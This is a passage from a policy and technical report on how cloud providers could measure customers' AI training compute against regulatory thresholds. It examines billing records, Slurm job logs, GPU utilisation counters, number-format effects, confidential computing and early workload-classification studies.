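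The filter can settle little for a current model such as Beam, from the American company Reflection. Beam probably passed the EU threshold, but the bill alone could not prove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the architecture-based formula. Reflection then used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. A bill for that stage would show about 7 million accelerator-hours, which is 5.7 × 10^25 operations even at the B200's 16-bit peak. If all the work in this stage counts, Beam passes the threshold as long as the chips averaged more than about 12% of that peak.

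### Computing that is missing from the bill

Ansari rated monitoring through billing records as "currently deployable", meaning that it has a working prototype or uses systems already in place, and named completeness as the method's main limitation. The systems Ansari had in mind are those providers use for billing, running their services and detecting fraud. They do collect the hours, but Ansari did not test whether they could identify a customer that had passed a threshold, and warned that nobody had tested how accurate and complete providers' reports are when customers try to evade them.

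Some of the missing computing appears on the bill in tokens rather than operations, because companies that offer a ready-made model over the internet usually charge by the token. AWS's export leaves the machine's ID blank for this kind of request. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their definition of a compute provider, but a developer can use one to generate private training data, and the EU counts the computation involved. Anyone who knows how many active parameters the model has can estimate the operations, since producing a token takes about two per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^23 operations to produce a trillion tokens, which is 2% of the EU threshold. Leaving this computing out therefore matters mainly for customers that are already close to the threshold or generate enormous amounts of data.

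Resellers cause a different problem, because the company that owns the machines bills the reseller and may not know who is using them. Several small customers can then look like one large one. Google lets resellers set up subaccounts, and its export identifies the subaccount instead of the reseller. If the reseller opens a subaccount for each customer, Google can keep their totals separate, but it may still depend on the reseller to know who each customer is.

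The customer's own bill may not help either. In one case in FOCUS's *Examples*, a reseller is listed as the seller, invoice issuer and host because the customer cannot see which cloud the reseller uses. Under FOCUS's *Host Provider Name*, the seller does not have to reveal the host. A regulator that started from such a bill would have to ask the reseller where the computing took place.

The largest gap is hardware that the developer owns. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own servers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so no cloud provider billed it for those 30.84 million hours. If Meta counted as a compute provider, as Heim and colleagues proposed for such companies, it could keep the same kind of record, and FOCUS already has an example for computing that a company buys from its own data centre. But a regulator would then be checking the developer's figure against another from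 the same developer.

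## Scheduler and allocation logs: from jobs to a training run

A bill shows how many accelerator-hours a customer used, but not whether they went into one model or many. A scheduler's log gives a better indication because it records each job separately.

A scheduler is the program that shares out a cluster's machines. A user submits a job, which is a request to run a program on, say, 64 machines for up to a week. The scheduler puts the job in a queue, starts the program once enough machines are free, and releases the machines when the job ends. It writes a job accounting record, which lists the job's owner, machines, start time, end time and outcome.

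### A job record in Slurm

SchedMD develops Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many research and AI clusters use. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that retrieves job records, lists more than 100 fields. The table shows the fields most useful for counting operations, with invented entries for a job on 512 machines that have eight H100s each.

| Field | Example | Use in counting | What it can disclose |
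|---|---|---|---|
| Account | novalab | Links jobs to a customer or team | Customer or team |
| User | mkeller | Links one person's jobs | A member of staff |
| JobID | 81204 | Links repeated runs of the same job | Nothing |
| JobName | aurora-pretrain | Links jobs in one project | Project name and purpose |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu:h100=4096, node=512 | Gives the number and type of chips | Size of the run |
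| NodeList | gpu001 to gpu512 | Lets the provider check its own machine records | Little |
| Start, End | 1 March 00:00, 9 March 12:00 | Gives the length of the job | Timing of the project |
| State | NODE_FAIL | Shows how the job ended | Little |
| Restarts | 0 | Shows how often Slurm has restarted the job | Little |
| WorkDir | /data/aurora/run3 | Links jobs that use the same folder | Project name |
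| SubmitLine | sbatch train.sh --load aurora/step-40000 | Can show which saved model the job started from | File names and settings |

A job's accelerator-hours are its number of GPUs multiplied by the time between its start and end. But Slurm does not record GPUs unless the operator configures it to. By default it tracks processors, memory, energy and machines, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. A customer in SchedMD's support ticket *sacct cannot print GPU usage information* got GPU counts only after adding each type of GPU to the configuration file. Without this setting, a provider would have to look up how many chips each machine in the node list has.

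The command's default settings can also lead to an undercount, because it searches only from midnight of the current day and shows only the latest run of a job that Slurm has restarted under the same ID. It also reports a job's full length even if the job began before the period being searched, so a provider adding up monthly use could count some hours twice. SchedMD provides options that correct all three problems, but the provider has to know to use them.

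Like a bill, a scheduler record does not include the number format. *OmniPilot* (2026) tried to use Slurm records from 500,000 jobs to learn how fast different models ran. The database had no fields for the model or its number format, and the paper could identify only 903 jobs that appeared to use vLLM, a popular program for running trained models.

Kubernetes, another common system for running AI work on clusters, has no accounting database of this kind by default. It keeps a description of each job and of its pods, the groups of processes that run on individual machines. The description includes the requested GPUs, the machine and the outcome, but it disappears when a user or an automatic clean-up deletes the job. The separate log of events expires after an hour by default. A provider that wants a history has to save it elsewhere, which can be done at very large scale. *Heterogeneity at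 Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of jobs from a customised Kubernetes system at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

### Who holds the log

In a managed cluster, the provider runs the scheduler, so it has the job records. For example, the Japanese cloud company SAKURA internet ran Slurm on a cluster of 800 H100s that one project used to develop medical language models. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analyses the project's jobs from the provider's side.

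A customer that rents bare metal (whole physical machines) or virtual machines usually installs its own scheduler. The provider then has only an allocation record, a log of which machines it assigned to which customer and when. The provider also knows how its network connects the machines. Heim and colleagues pointed out that these connections show whether two machines could have worked on the same job.

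Sometimes a third company supplies the scheduler. *From Detection to Recovery* describes the cluster that trained Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Lablup supplied the scheduler and Upstage developed the model. A law that required "the cloud provider" to keep job records would have to specify which of these companies that term covers.

A customer that runs its own scheduler can edit or delete the scheduler's records. If a regulator asked for them, the provider could compare them with its own allocation record. Every job should fall within the period when the customer had the machines, and the customer should be able to explain any long stretch with no jobs.

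When a cluster is used almost continuously for one model, its allocation record may be nearly as good as its job records. In the Solar Open project, training sessions on 60 machines ran for about 96.6% of a 73-day period. With eight B200s per machine, that is about 812,000 accelerator-hours. An allocation record for all 63 machines over the same period would show 883,000, or 9% more. Job records are more useful when a customer runs many projects at once, because the allocation record combines them all.

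### Why a job is not a training run

Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, every hour or few hours. When something fails, they start a new job from the latest checkpoint. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours. ByteDance had more than 100 failures in a run of several weeks, according to *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reports that Nvidia monitored 174 jobs in one pre-training run.

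The Solar Open cluster had 224 multi-machine sessions in 73 days, and the longest lasted 9.3 days. Even at the B200's 8-bit peak, that session could have performed only 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Together, the 60-machine sessions could have performed 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, but a provider that checked each session separately would not have flagged the customer.

But the sessions belonged to four versions of the training run, labelled v2 to v5. The labels do not show whether later versions reused earlier weights, so some of this computing may not count toward the threshold.

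Failed attempts and repeated work add little to the total. Across 23 sessions that ended abnormally, the Solar Open team lost an average of about an hour of training since the last checkpoint. The total loss of 22.6 hours was less than 2% of the 1,294 hours of training in the period studied. Restarts can also slow the work that follows. In one pre-training configuration in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, utilisation was 21% at steady speed but 18% when the average included the warm-up after restarts. A provider that applied the steady rate to all the training time would overestimate the operations by about a sixth.

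Developers also stop jobs deliberately. They often set a high maximum number of training steps, watch the results and cancel the job once the model stops improving. Konishi and colleagues found that cancelled jobs took 73.5% of all GPU time at SAKURA internet. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of jobs but only 0.3% of GPU time, because most failed soon after starting. A provider that counted only jobs marked "completed" would have missed about three-quarters of the GPU time.

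Runs are split too when the scheduler pre-empts a low-priority job, stopping it to free its machines for a more important one. This is common for cheaper, interruptible capacity. A customer can also change the size of a cluster during a run, and Slurm starts a new record when it resizes a job.

Later stages of training usually run as separate jobs, often on fewer machines. The medical project at SAKURA internet mostly used 17 to 32 machines per job while it continued the pre-training of two existing models, then shifted towards jobs with 3 to 16 machines, probably for fine-tuning. A provider that looked only for large jobs would miss this later training, which also counts toward the model's total.

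### Joining the records

Suppose a customer trains a model called Aurora on H100s, and its Slurm log contains these five records.

| Work | Job ID | User | Job name | GPUs | Hours | State | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 81204 | mkeller | aurora-pretrain | 4,096 | 204 | NODE_FAIL | 835,584 |
| Pre-training, restarted | 81204 | mkeller | aurora-pretrain | 4,096 | 252 | CANCELLED | 1,032,192 |
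| Pre-training, fewer machines | 83377 | mkeller | aurora-pretrain-b | 3,584 | 192 | TIMEOUT | 688,128 |
| Training on longer texts | 85910 | mkeller | aurora-long | 2,048 | 96 | COMPLETED | 196,608 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86640 | spatel | rl-test7 | 1,024 | 168 | CANCELLED | 172,032 |

The first job stopped when a machine failed, and Slurm restarted it under the same job ID. The engineers later cancelled it to change a setting, then resumed from a checkpoint with fewer machines. The resumed job has a new ID, but the job name and user still connect it, and the stage that trained on longer texts, to the earlier work. The reinforcement learning ran under a different user and an uninformative name, so the provider can connect it only through the account, a shared folder or a submission command that names the checkpoint.

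The total depends on which records the provider joins:

| Records included | Operations at the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|
| Completed jobs only | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| Latest run of each job ID, as Slurm shows by default | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| All runs with "aurora" in the job name | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| All runs on the account | 1.04 × 10^25 |

Only the last method puts the customer over 10^25. It is also the simplest and does not require the provider to read project names, but it would count any unrelated work on the same account.

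Matching jobs by name can work well if the customer names them consistently. Lablup grouped consecutive sessions with the same task name and found 12 chains of automatic retries, with 73 attempts in all. But customers choose the names, so one that wanted to hide a training run could give every job a different name.

### What the fields disclose

The fields that best separate one model's training from another's are also the most sensitive. A job name or folder can reveal an unannounced product, and usernames can show which employees work on it. The submission command may include training settings. Slurm can also store a job's comments, full script and software environment if the operator enables this. *OmniPilot* avoids searching job scripts because of the privacy risk.

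On a shared cluster, ordinary users may also see this information. Slurm's command shows them only their own jobs by default, but they can ask for everyone's unless the administrator has restricted access.

A provider could reduce the risk by always replacing a given name with the same code. It could still match identical names, but it could no longer see that "aurora-pretrain" and "aurora-pretrain-b" are related. Alternatively, it could have customers label every job in a training run with the same meaningless code. Slurm already has a field, WCKey, for grouping work across accounts. The provider would depend on customers to label jobs honestly, but it could compare the labelled total with the account's total and ask about any large difference.

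### What published traces show

Some cluster operators publish traces, which are edited copies of their logs, so that researchers can study scheduling. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have released research based on such data. Li and colleagues compared Alibaba's newest trace with three older ones.

| Trace | Year of data | Length | Jobs | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, ASI | 2025 | 6 months | 14 million | 155,410 |
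| Acme | 2023 | 6 months | 1.09 million | 4,704 |
| Alibaba, PAI | 2020 | 2 months | 1.26 million | 6,742 |
| Helios | 2020 | 6 months | 3.36 million | 6,416 |

A few large, long jobs account for most of the computing. At SAKURA internet, 76.9% of jobs used a single machine but took only 1.8% of GPU time, while the 3.3% of jobs with 17 or more machines took 73.3%. About one in seven jobs with 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week. Konishi and colleagues noted that earlier studies of larger clusters, including Microsoft's, found the same imbalance. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that jobs longer than a day took 70% of GPU-hours on a much smaller MIT cluster with 448 GPUs. A provider reconstructing a training run could therefore start with a small fraction of its job records.

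Failures are also common in the traces. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* reports that Acme's operators had about two infrastructure failures a day while developing language models.

Assigned chips are not always busy. In Alibaba's newest trace, the median service running finished models for users kept its GPUs' processing cores only 6% busy. At SAKURA internet, the median job with 17 to 32 machines kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one machine. Idle time should therefore distort the totals less for large jobs, which matter most for a training threshold, although a busy chip can still run far below its peak speed.

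The newest trace also suggests that a provider that knows the chip can convert a job's hours to operations fairly easily. More than 99% of jobs specified a GPU model, compared with 6% in an earlier study, and fewer than 1% used more than one type.

Outsiders cannot do this conversion for at least 59% of the chips in the fleet, because Alibaba replaced the names of non-Nvidia chips with codes such as "XPU-A". To protect sensitive information, Alibaba also reduced job priorities to two levels. It masked sensitive information in an earlier two-week trace from a cluster of more than 800 machines as well. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which used the newest trace to study power demand, notes that the trace comes with a research-use condition. A provider might need permission to build a commercial monitoring tool with it.

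A bigger problem for anyone designing such a tool is that the newest trace omits the pre-training of Alibaba's largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters. The largest generative AI job in the trace used more than 2,000 GPUs and 800,000 GPU-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 800,000 GPU-hours would be about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

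## Chip counters and the accuracy of conversion

A scheduler's log shows which chips a job had and for how long, but the provider still has to estimate how much of their capacity it used, and that estimate can be badly wrong. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its own clusters, it found that training averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, half the 40% that many estimates assume. Engineers training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on. Removing it raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5, but a bill would have recorded each chip-hour the same way before and after.

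Both cases come from *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, which five Nvidia engineers published in May 2026. The paper introduces Overall FLOP Utilization, a measure of utilisation that needs no access to the code running on the chips. It combines two readings that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already provide.

### From active cycles to operations

An H100 has 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block contains ordinary cores, which do general arithmetic, and matrix units, which multiply grids of numbers and which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. In one clock cycle, a block's matrix units can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its ordinary cores can perform 256 on 32-bit numbers. Training a language model consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, so the engineers counted only the matrix units.

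These units run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives the chip's 16-bit peak:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second

A chip falls short of its peak when the matrix units sit idle, or when it slows its clock to limit heat and power. Its actual speed is therefore:

132 × 4,096 × share of cycles active × actual clock

Dividing the actual speed by the peak leaves:

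utilisation = share of cycles in which the matrix units are active × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

If an H100's matrix units are active in 50% of cycles and its clock averages 1,464 MHz, or 80% of the maximum, its utilisation is 40% and it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour.

The chip's clock speed affects the accuracy of the conversion. In a test shown in NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation, an A100's matrix units were active in about 93% of cycles, but the program achieved only 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of the chip's peak, probably because the chip was running below its maximum clock speed. A provider that used the 93% figure alone would have overestimated the operations by 15%.

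The choice of counter also matters. The same documentation describes a more general counter, which measures the share of time a multiprocessor has work assigned. This includes time spent waiting for data from memory, which may explain the doubtful 85% in the Thomson calculation.

### Padding, clock readings and the right peak

The Nvidia engineers measured how far the formula's results could differ from the true values. One cause of error is padding. Software divides large matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills any unused space in the last tiles with zeros, which the matrix units also multiply. With tiles 256 columns wide, for example, a matrix 4,100 columns wide needs 17 tiles, or 4,352 columns, which adds 6% to the work.

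In tests on square matrices at least 4,096 wide, padding added an average of 2–3% to the work if the width was a multiple of 128, and around 5% if it was not. The worst cases were about 9% and 12%, respectively. For matrices less than 512 wide, padding could add more than 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

Clock readings cause a smaller error. The activity counter averages over the whole interval between readings, but a clock reading records the speed at a single moment, and the speed changes constantly. During one long multiplication on an H100, it ranged from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz, with an average of 1,352. (At that average, matrix units that never paused would reach only 74% of the chip's peak, which is another reason a total calculated at peak is too high.) To test the effect of reading the clock only at intervals, the engineers ran a GB200, a chip from the generation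 after the H100, for 3,000 seconds and compared readings taken every second with less frequent ones. Even with 30 seconds between readings, the 95% confidence interval was at most ±0.22 percentage points, on a utilisation of about 55%. They advise against longer intervals because the activity counter averages over 30 seconds at most.

A provider can also divide by the wrong maximum clock speed. An H100's matrix units have a maximum of 1,830 MHz, but the rest of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, and using the higher figure would make every estimate about 8% too low. Nvidia has not published a separate maximum for the GB200's matrix units, so the engineers used the chip's general maximum, which reproduces the advertised peak.

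The formula leaves out operations done by the ordinary cores. The engineers considered these negligible, based on earlier research that matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in one layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The share can be much larger in other kinds of model. *Performance Analysis and Optimization of 3D Generative Diffusion Models across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that before optimisation, the matrix units of an H100 were active only 1.4% of the time and the ordinary cores 20.6%. At the H100's rates per cycle, the ordinary cores would have done nearly half the operations, and the formula would miss all of these. One optimisation shifted more work to the matrix units, which would cut the missing share to about 8%. Anyone training a model large enough to approach a legal threshold has a strong reason to make the same change, because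 the matrix units are 16 times as fast as the ordinary cores.

### Controlled tests

To test the whole method, the engineers ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for five minutes each. They knew exactly how many operations each required, so they could compare the counters' estimate with the true utilisation. The errors in the table are in percentage points of utilisation.

| Chip | Number format | Average error | Tests within 2 points | Within 2 points after correcting for padding |
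|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.9 | 64% | 100% |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.5 | 44% | 99% |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.6 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200 | 16-bit | 1.1 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.1 | 65% | 99% or more |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 0.6 | 96% | 100% |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 1.2 | 87% | 95% |

TF32 stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision. The correction for padding is of little use to a cloud provider, because the engineers had to analyse each multiplication with a profiling tool, and a provider cannot do that to a customer's software. The relevant errors are therefore the uncorrected ones, which are still small. In every row, at least 86% of the tests were within five points.

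An error of the same number of percentage points matters more when utilisation is low. Two percentage points is 4% of a 50% reading but 10% of a 20% reading. If the provider knows the hours and the peak exactly, its count of operations is wrong by the same percentage as the reading.

### 608 real training jobs

The engineers then examined 608 jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. Nobody knew the true number of operations in these jobs, so the engineers compared the estimate from the counters with the training software's estimate, which was based on the model's design, much like the EU's architecture-based method.

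Average utilisation was almost the same whether estimated by software (25.1%) or by chip counters (25.0%). For individual jobs, however, the two estimates differed by an average of 6.2 points, about a quarter of the typical reading, and their correlation was only 0.53 (1 would be perfect). The averages matched because high and low estimates cancelled out across the whole group. A provider adding up one customer's jobs can't rely on this, because jobs in the same training run use similar software and their estimates are likely to err in the same direction.

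The gap depended heavily on the size of the job. The last column below divides each group's average gap by its average utilisation.

| GPUs in job | Jobs | Average utilisation by software | Average gap in points | Gap relative to utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
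| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

For jobs with 512 or more GPUs, the average gap was between 2% and 15%, within the 30% margin that the EU allows developers. This is encouraging because a run that passes 10^25 operations needs thousands of chips. But all the jobs came from one research group using one training program, and only nine of them used 5,888 GPUs.

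Some of the largest gaps came from software errors. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54.27% utilisation, which would have made the job among the most efficient in the fleet, but the counters gave 25.58%. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of its parts. It compressed the data before passing it to these parts, but the software calculated their work as if the data were still full size. This inflated the total about threefold, and the corrected utilisation was 18.45%.

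A similar mistake affected models that combined several types of layer. The software treated every layer as the standard type and reported 24.51%, while the counters measured 15.56%. After a correction, the two figures agreed to within 3–4% in later runs of a similar model. When the engineers left out the 82 jobs affected by the two mistakes, the overall correlation rose to 0.78.

A developer that relied on the faulty software for the 288-GPU job would have reported almost three times too many operations. A provider with counter readings could have noticed the error. But the counters may also have been wrong, because their reading was still 39% above the corrected figure, and the engineers did not explain this remaining gap.

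### Why the number format matters

The study's largest example is a language model that an Nvidia lab pre-trained on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The engineers analysed 711 hours of training across 174 jobs, or 4.4 million accelerator-hours. They included only jobs that used all 6,144 GPUs and had regular readings, so the full run was probably longer.

The training mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Each halving of the format doubles the chip's peak, so the same hours allow very different totals:

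| Format assumed | Peak per GPU (operations per second) | Operations at peak | Utilisation needed to pass 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 5 × 10^15 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 13% |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6% |

The run passed the EU threshold only if it performed operations at more than about 25% of the 16-bit peak. Nvidia published the run's utilisation only relative to the run's average, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed the threshold.

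Even with the actual reading, a provider would need to know the number format to tell whether the computing passed the threshold. The activity counter records that the matrix units were working, but not the size of the numbers they processed. If it gave an average utilisation of 20%, the total would be 7.9 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format, which is below the threshold, but 1.6 × 10^25 in 8-bit or 3.1 × 10^25 in 4-bit, which are both above it.

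For a mixture of formats, the engineers calculated an effective peak:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak for that format)

If half the operations were 4-bit, a quarter 8-bit and a quarter 16-bit, the effective peak would be 5 × 10^15 per second, and the run would pass 10^25 at 13% utilisation. But a provider can't calculate this peak without knowing what share of the customer's operations ran at each precision.

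During the Nvidia run, the lab sometimes switched to using only 16-bit numbers while fixing problems. The number of operations per second stayed roughly the same, but utilisation rose because the chips' peak rate is lower for 16-bit numbers. A provider that calculated operations from utilisation and assumed one format throughout would have wrongly recorded an increase.

When the engineers did account for the format, the counters agreed with the software to within one point on average, in both mixed and 16-bit training, and the correlation between job averages was 0.977. Separate tests on large matrices suggest that the conversion gets slightly less accurate as number formats use fewer bits. Estimated from the counters, 16-bit multiplication was 1.85 times as fast as TF32, which is 4% above the measured 1.78. The estimates were 7% too high for 8-bit (3.51 instead of 3.27) and 11% too high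 for 4-bit (6.75 instead of 6.10).

The chip can count operations separately for each format, and the engineers used those counts in their laboratory tests. But the profiling tool that collects the counts slows down the program and has to be set up for each job. A provider would more likely have to ask the customer which format the job used, or assume the fastest one.

A provider that has counter readings but doesn't know the number format can assume the fastest one and still get a tighter upper bound than accelerator-hours alone would give. At the 4-bit peak, the hours in the Nvidia run allow 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so a provider with only a bill would also have to flag the run for the 10^26 threshold. If counters showed average utilisation below about 64%, the provider could rule out that those hours crossed the threshold, whatever the format.

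### Repeated and discarded work

Counters also include operations that the law leaves out, such as calculations repeated to save memory. Developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass.

Nvidia's engineers found that software and chip counters gave different utilisation figures for an 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and video, trained on 256 GB200s. The software's figure was 26% and the counters' was 34%. The software had counted each training step as three times the work of a forward pass, but the training run repeated the forward pass, which made it four times. Including the repeated work raised the software's figure to 33%.

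For EU law, the original 26% was the better figure, and a count based on 34% would be 31% too high. Repeated work alone can therefore push a provider's estimate past the EU's error margin. A provider that knew about the repeated work could correct its count by multiplying by three-quarters, but the setting is in the customer's software, so the provider may not know.

The counters also include discarded training and experiments. These errors and padding all raise the estimate. A low reading is therefore good evidence that a customer's work on those chips stayed below a threshold. The customer needs to explain a high reading.

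### Who can read the counters

Nvidia's standard tool for collecting these readings is Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM. It takes a reading every second by default and needs administrator privileges on the machine. Access to the counters therefore depends largely on who controls the operating system.

In managed services, the provider often sets up the collection of counter readings. Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to metrics* lists matrix-unit activity among the readings for its managed Kubernetes service, and Google Cloud's *GPU metrics* lists the same reading for one of its managed services. Google also configures DCGM in advance on machines in its Kubernetes service, according to abhijithmp and Ketkar's *GCE GPU monitoring guide*.

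The customer administers an ordinary virtual machine, so the provider usually needs the customer to install a program that collects GPU readings. The American cloud company Crusoe collects these readings only from machines with its telemetry program installed, according to its *Virtual Machines Metrics*. It publishes them every 60 seconds, but Nvidia's engineers recommend an interval of no more than 30 seconds. Google Cloud's *Monitor GPUs* describes a similar program for Google's virtual machines.

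The customer can also interrupt the collection. DCGM has a pause command because some of Nvidia's developer tools need the same counters, and while paused, DCGM returns blank values until someone restarts it. A provider could assume that the chips ran at peak during the missing time, but this would quickly inflate the estimate. If true utilisation was 25% and a tenth of the readings were missing, the estimate would be 32.5%, which is 30% too high.

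Google takes some readings from outside the virtual machine, where the customer cannot interfere. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* lists the published readings, which include how long each GPU was busy, how much power it used and whether its multiprocessors were active, but not the activity of the matrix units. Google could use these readings to subtract idle time from a customer's total, but not to count operations. They cover only reserved machines, which is a minor limitation for large training runs.

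Providers may be able to read chip counters even on bare metal, which looks like the hardest case because the customer controls the whole operating system. Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection, which technicians use to monitor and repair the machine. NVIDIA's manual for its Mission Control software lists the readings that may be available through this controller on a GB200 system, including the two the formula needs, the activity of the matrix units and the GPU's operating speed. Google has published a configuration file for such a controller that also requests a set of GPU performance readings, so Google may be able to see more than it shows its customers.

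A provider with access to the controller could therefore estimate operations without the customer's help. According to the manual, the available readings vary with the hardware and its built-in software. Nvidia's engineers tested only readings collected through DCGM in their production study, so someone would have to check that the controller's readings are as accurate as DCGM's.

If they are, a customer would find it hard to hide training from the counters. The pauses and dummy calculations that Heim and colleagues warned about would not help, because pauses lower average utilisation without reducing the total number of operations, and dummy calculations on the matrix units increase that total. To keep the count down, a customer would have to move the work to the ordinary cores, which would run it at a sixteenth of the speed or less.

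Confidential computing blocks both routes. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the chips turn off their performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use the readings to infer what a program is doing. The management controller can then read only basic information about the GPU's health. A development mode makes the counters available again but removes that protection. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that even the customer cannot use the company's profiling tools in its mode for protecting machines with several GPUs.

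Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would provide proof of computation. On these chips, that proof would have to come from the customer's certified software instead of the counters.

Confidential mode also slows training. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, measured an 18–32% loss in training speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. A provider hosting a customer who uses this mode would have to estimate the customer's computing from accelerator-hours alone, and would record 22–47% more of them for the same training.

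## Experiments in telling training from other use

After counting a customer's operations, a provider still has to separate training from inference (running a finished model), because serving a model to the public does not count toward a cumulative threshold.

Large developers use a great deal of computing for both training and inference. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split. The first figure comes from a press report. Epoch AI worked out the second from the company's reported revenue and profit margin, so it is less certain.

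At $5 per H100-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed, $2.7 billion would buy 540 million accelerator-hours. Even at 10% utilisation and without any training, those hours would yield 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the highest threshold in law. This estimate is rough because Anthropic does not rent only H100s, but the company's use has also grown since. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

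Much of this use appears in cloud providers' records. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small part of research spending on computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A provider would therefore also have to separate the final run from the developer's experiments. Researchers have made progress on separating training from inference, but in the experiments below they did not try to identify the final run.

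### What makes training recognisable

Heim and colleagues use the term workload classification for sorting jobs into types, such as training and inference, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Training is distinguishable from inference because it has a repeating pattern that inference lacks. Each training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, in which the chips adjust the model's weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The speed of the update depends more on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory than on how fast it can calculate, so the chip's power use dips briefly during each update.

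Very large training runs should have other recognisable features. Heim and colleagues expected them to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. A provider could write simple rules based on these features or use them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort jobs.

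### The MIT Supercloud experiments

Early evidence for classifiers came from an MIT cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 chips. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran well-known neural networks from ten families, such as ResNet for images and BERT for text, and recorded seven readings from each GPU: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was free and in use, two temperatures, and power draw.

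The classifiers used about one minute of readings to identify which of 26 network designs a job was running. The best classifier was right 93% of the time when that minute came from the middle of the job, but only 83% of the time when it was the first minute, probably because most jobs start by loading data in much the same way.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, instead used the whole of each recording, divided into 100 or 1,000 stretches. They gave the classifier the average of each reading in each stretch, or a measure of how much it varied. This raised accuracy to just over 95%.

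Every labelled job behind the 95% figure was a training job, so the classifiers learned to tell one kind of network from another and never had to distinguish training from inference or from non-AI work. Even so, work on AI governance has since cited the figure as evidence that providers can detect training. Ansari, for example, described it as accuracy in "identifying AI training".

The test was also easier than a provider's task would be. The researchers ran the jobs themselves with standard software, and nobody tried to disguise them. The text models were more than a thousand times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1 model. Weiss and colleagues also split their data by GPU recording rather than by job, so recordings from the same job could appear in both the training data and the test data, which would make the test easier still.

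### Separating training from inference

In April 2026, Ansari judged that workload classification could be deployed only where customers cooperate, because nobody had systematically tested it against customers who did not. Two studies later that year ran such tests, and they also tested the distinction that matters for a regulatory threshold.

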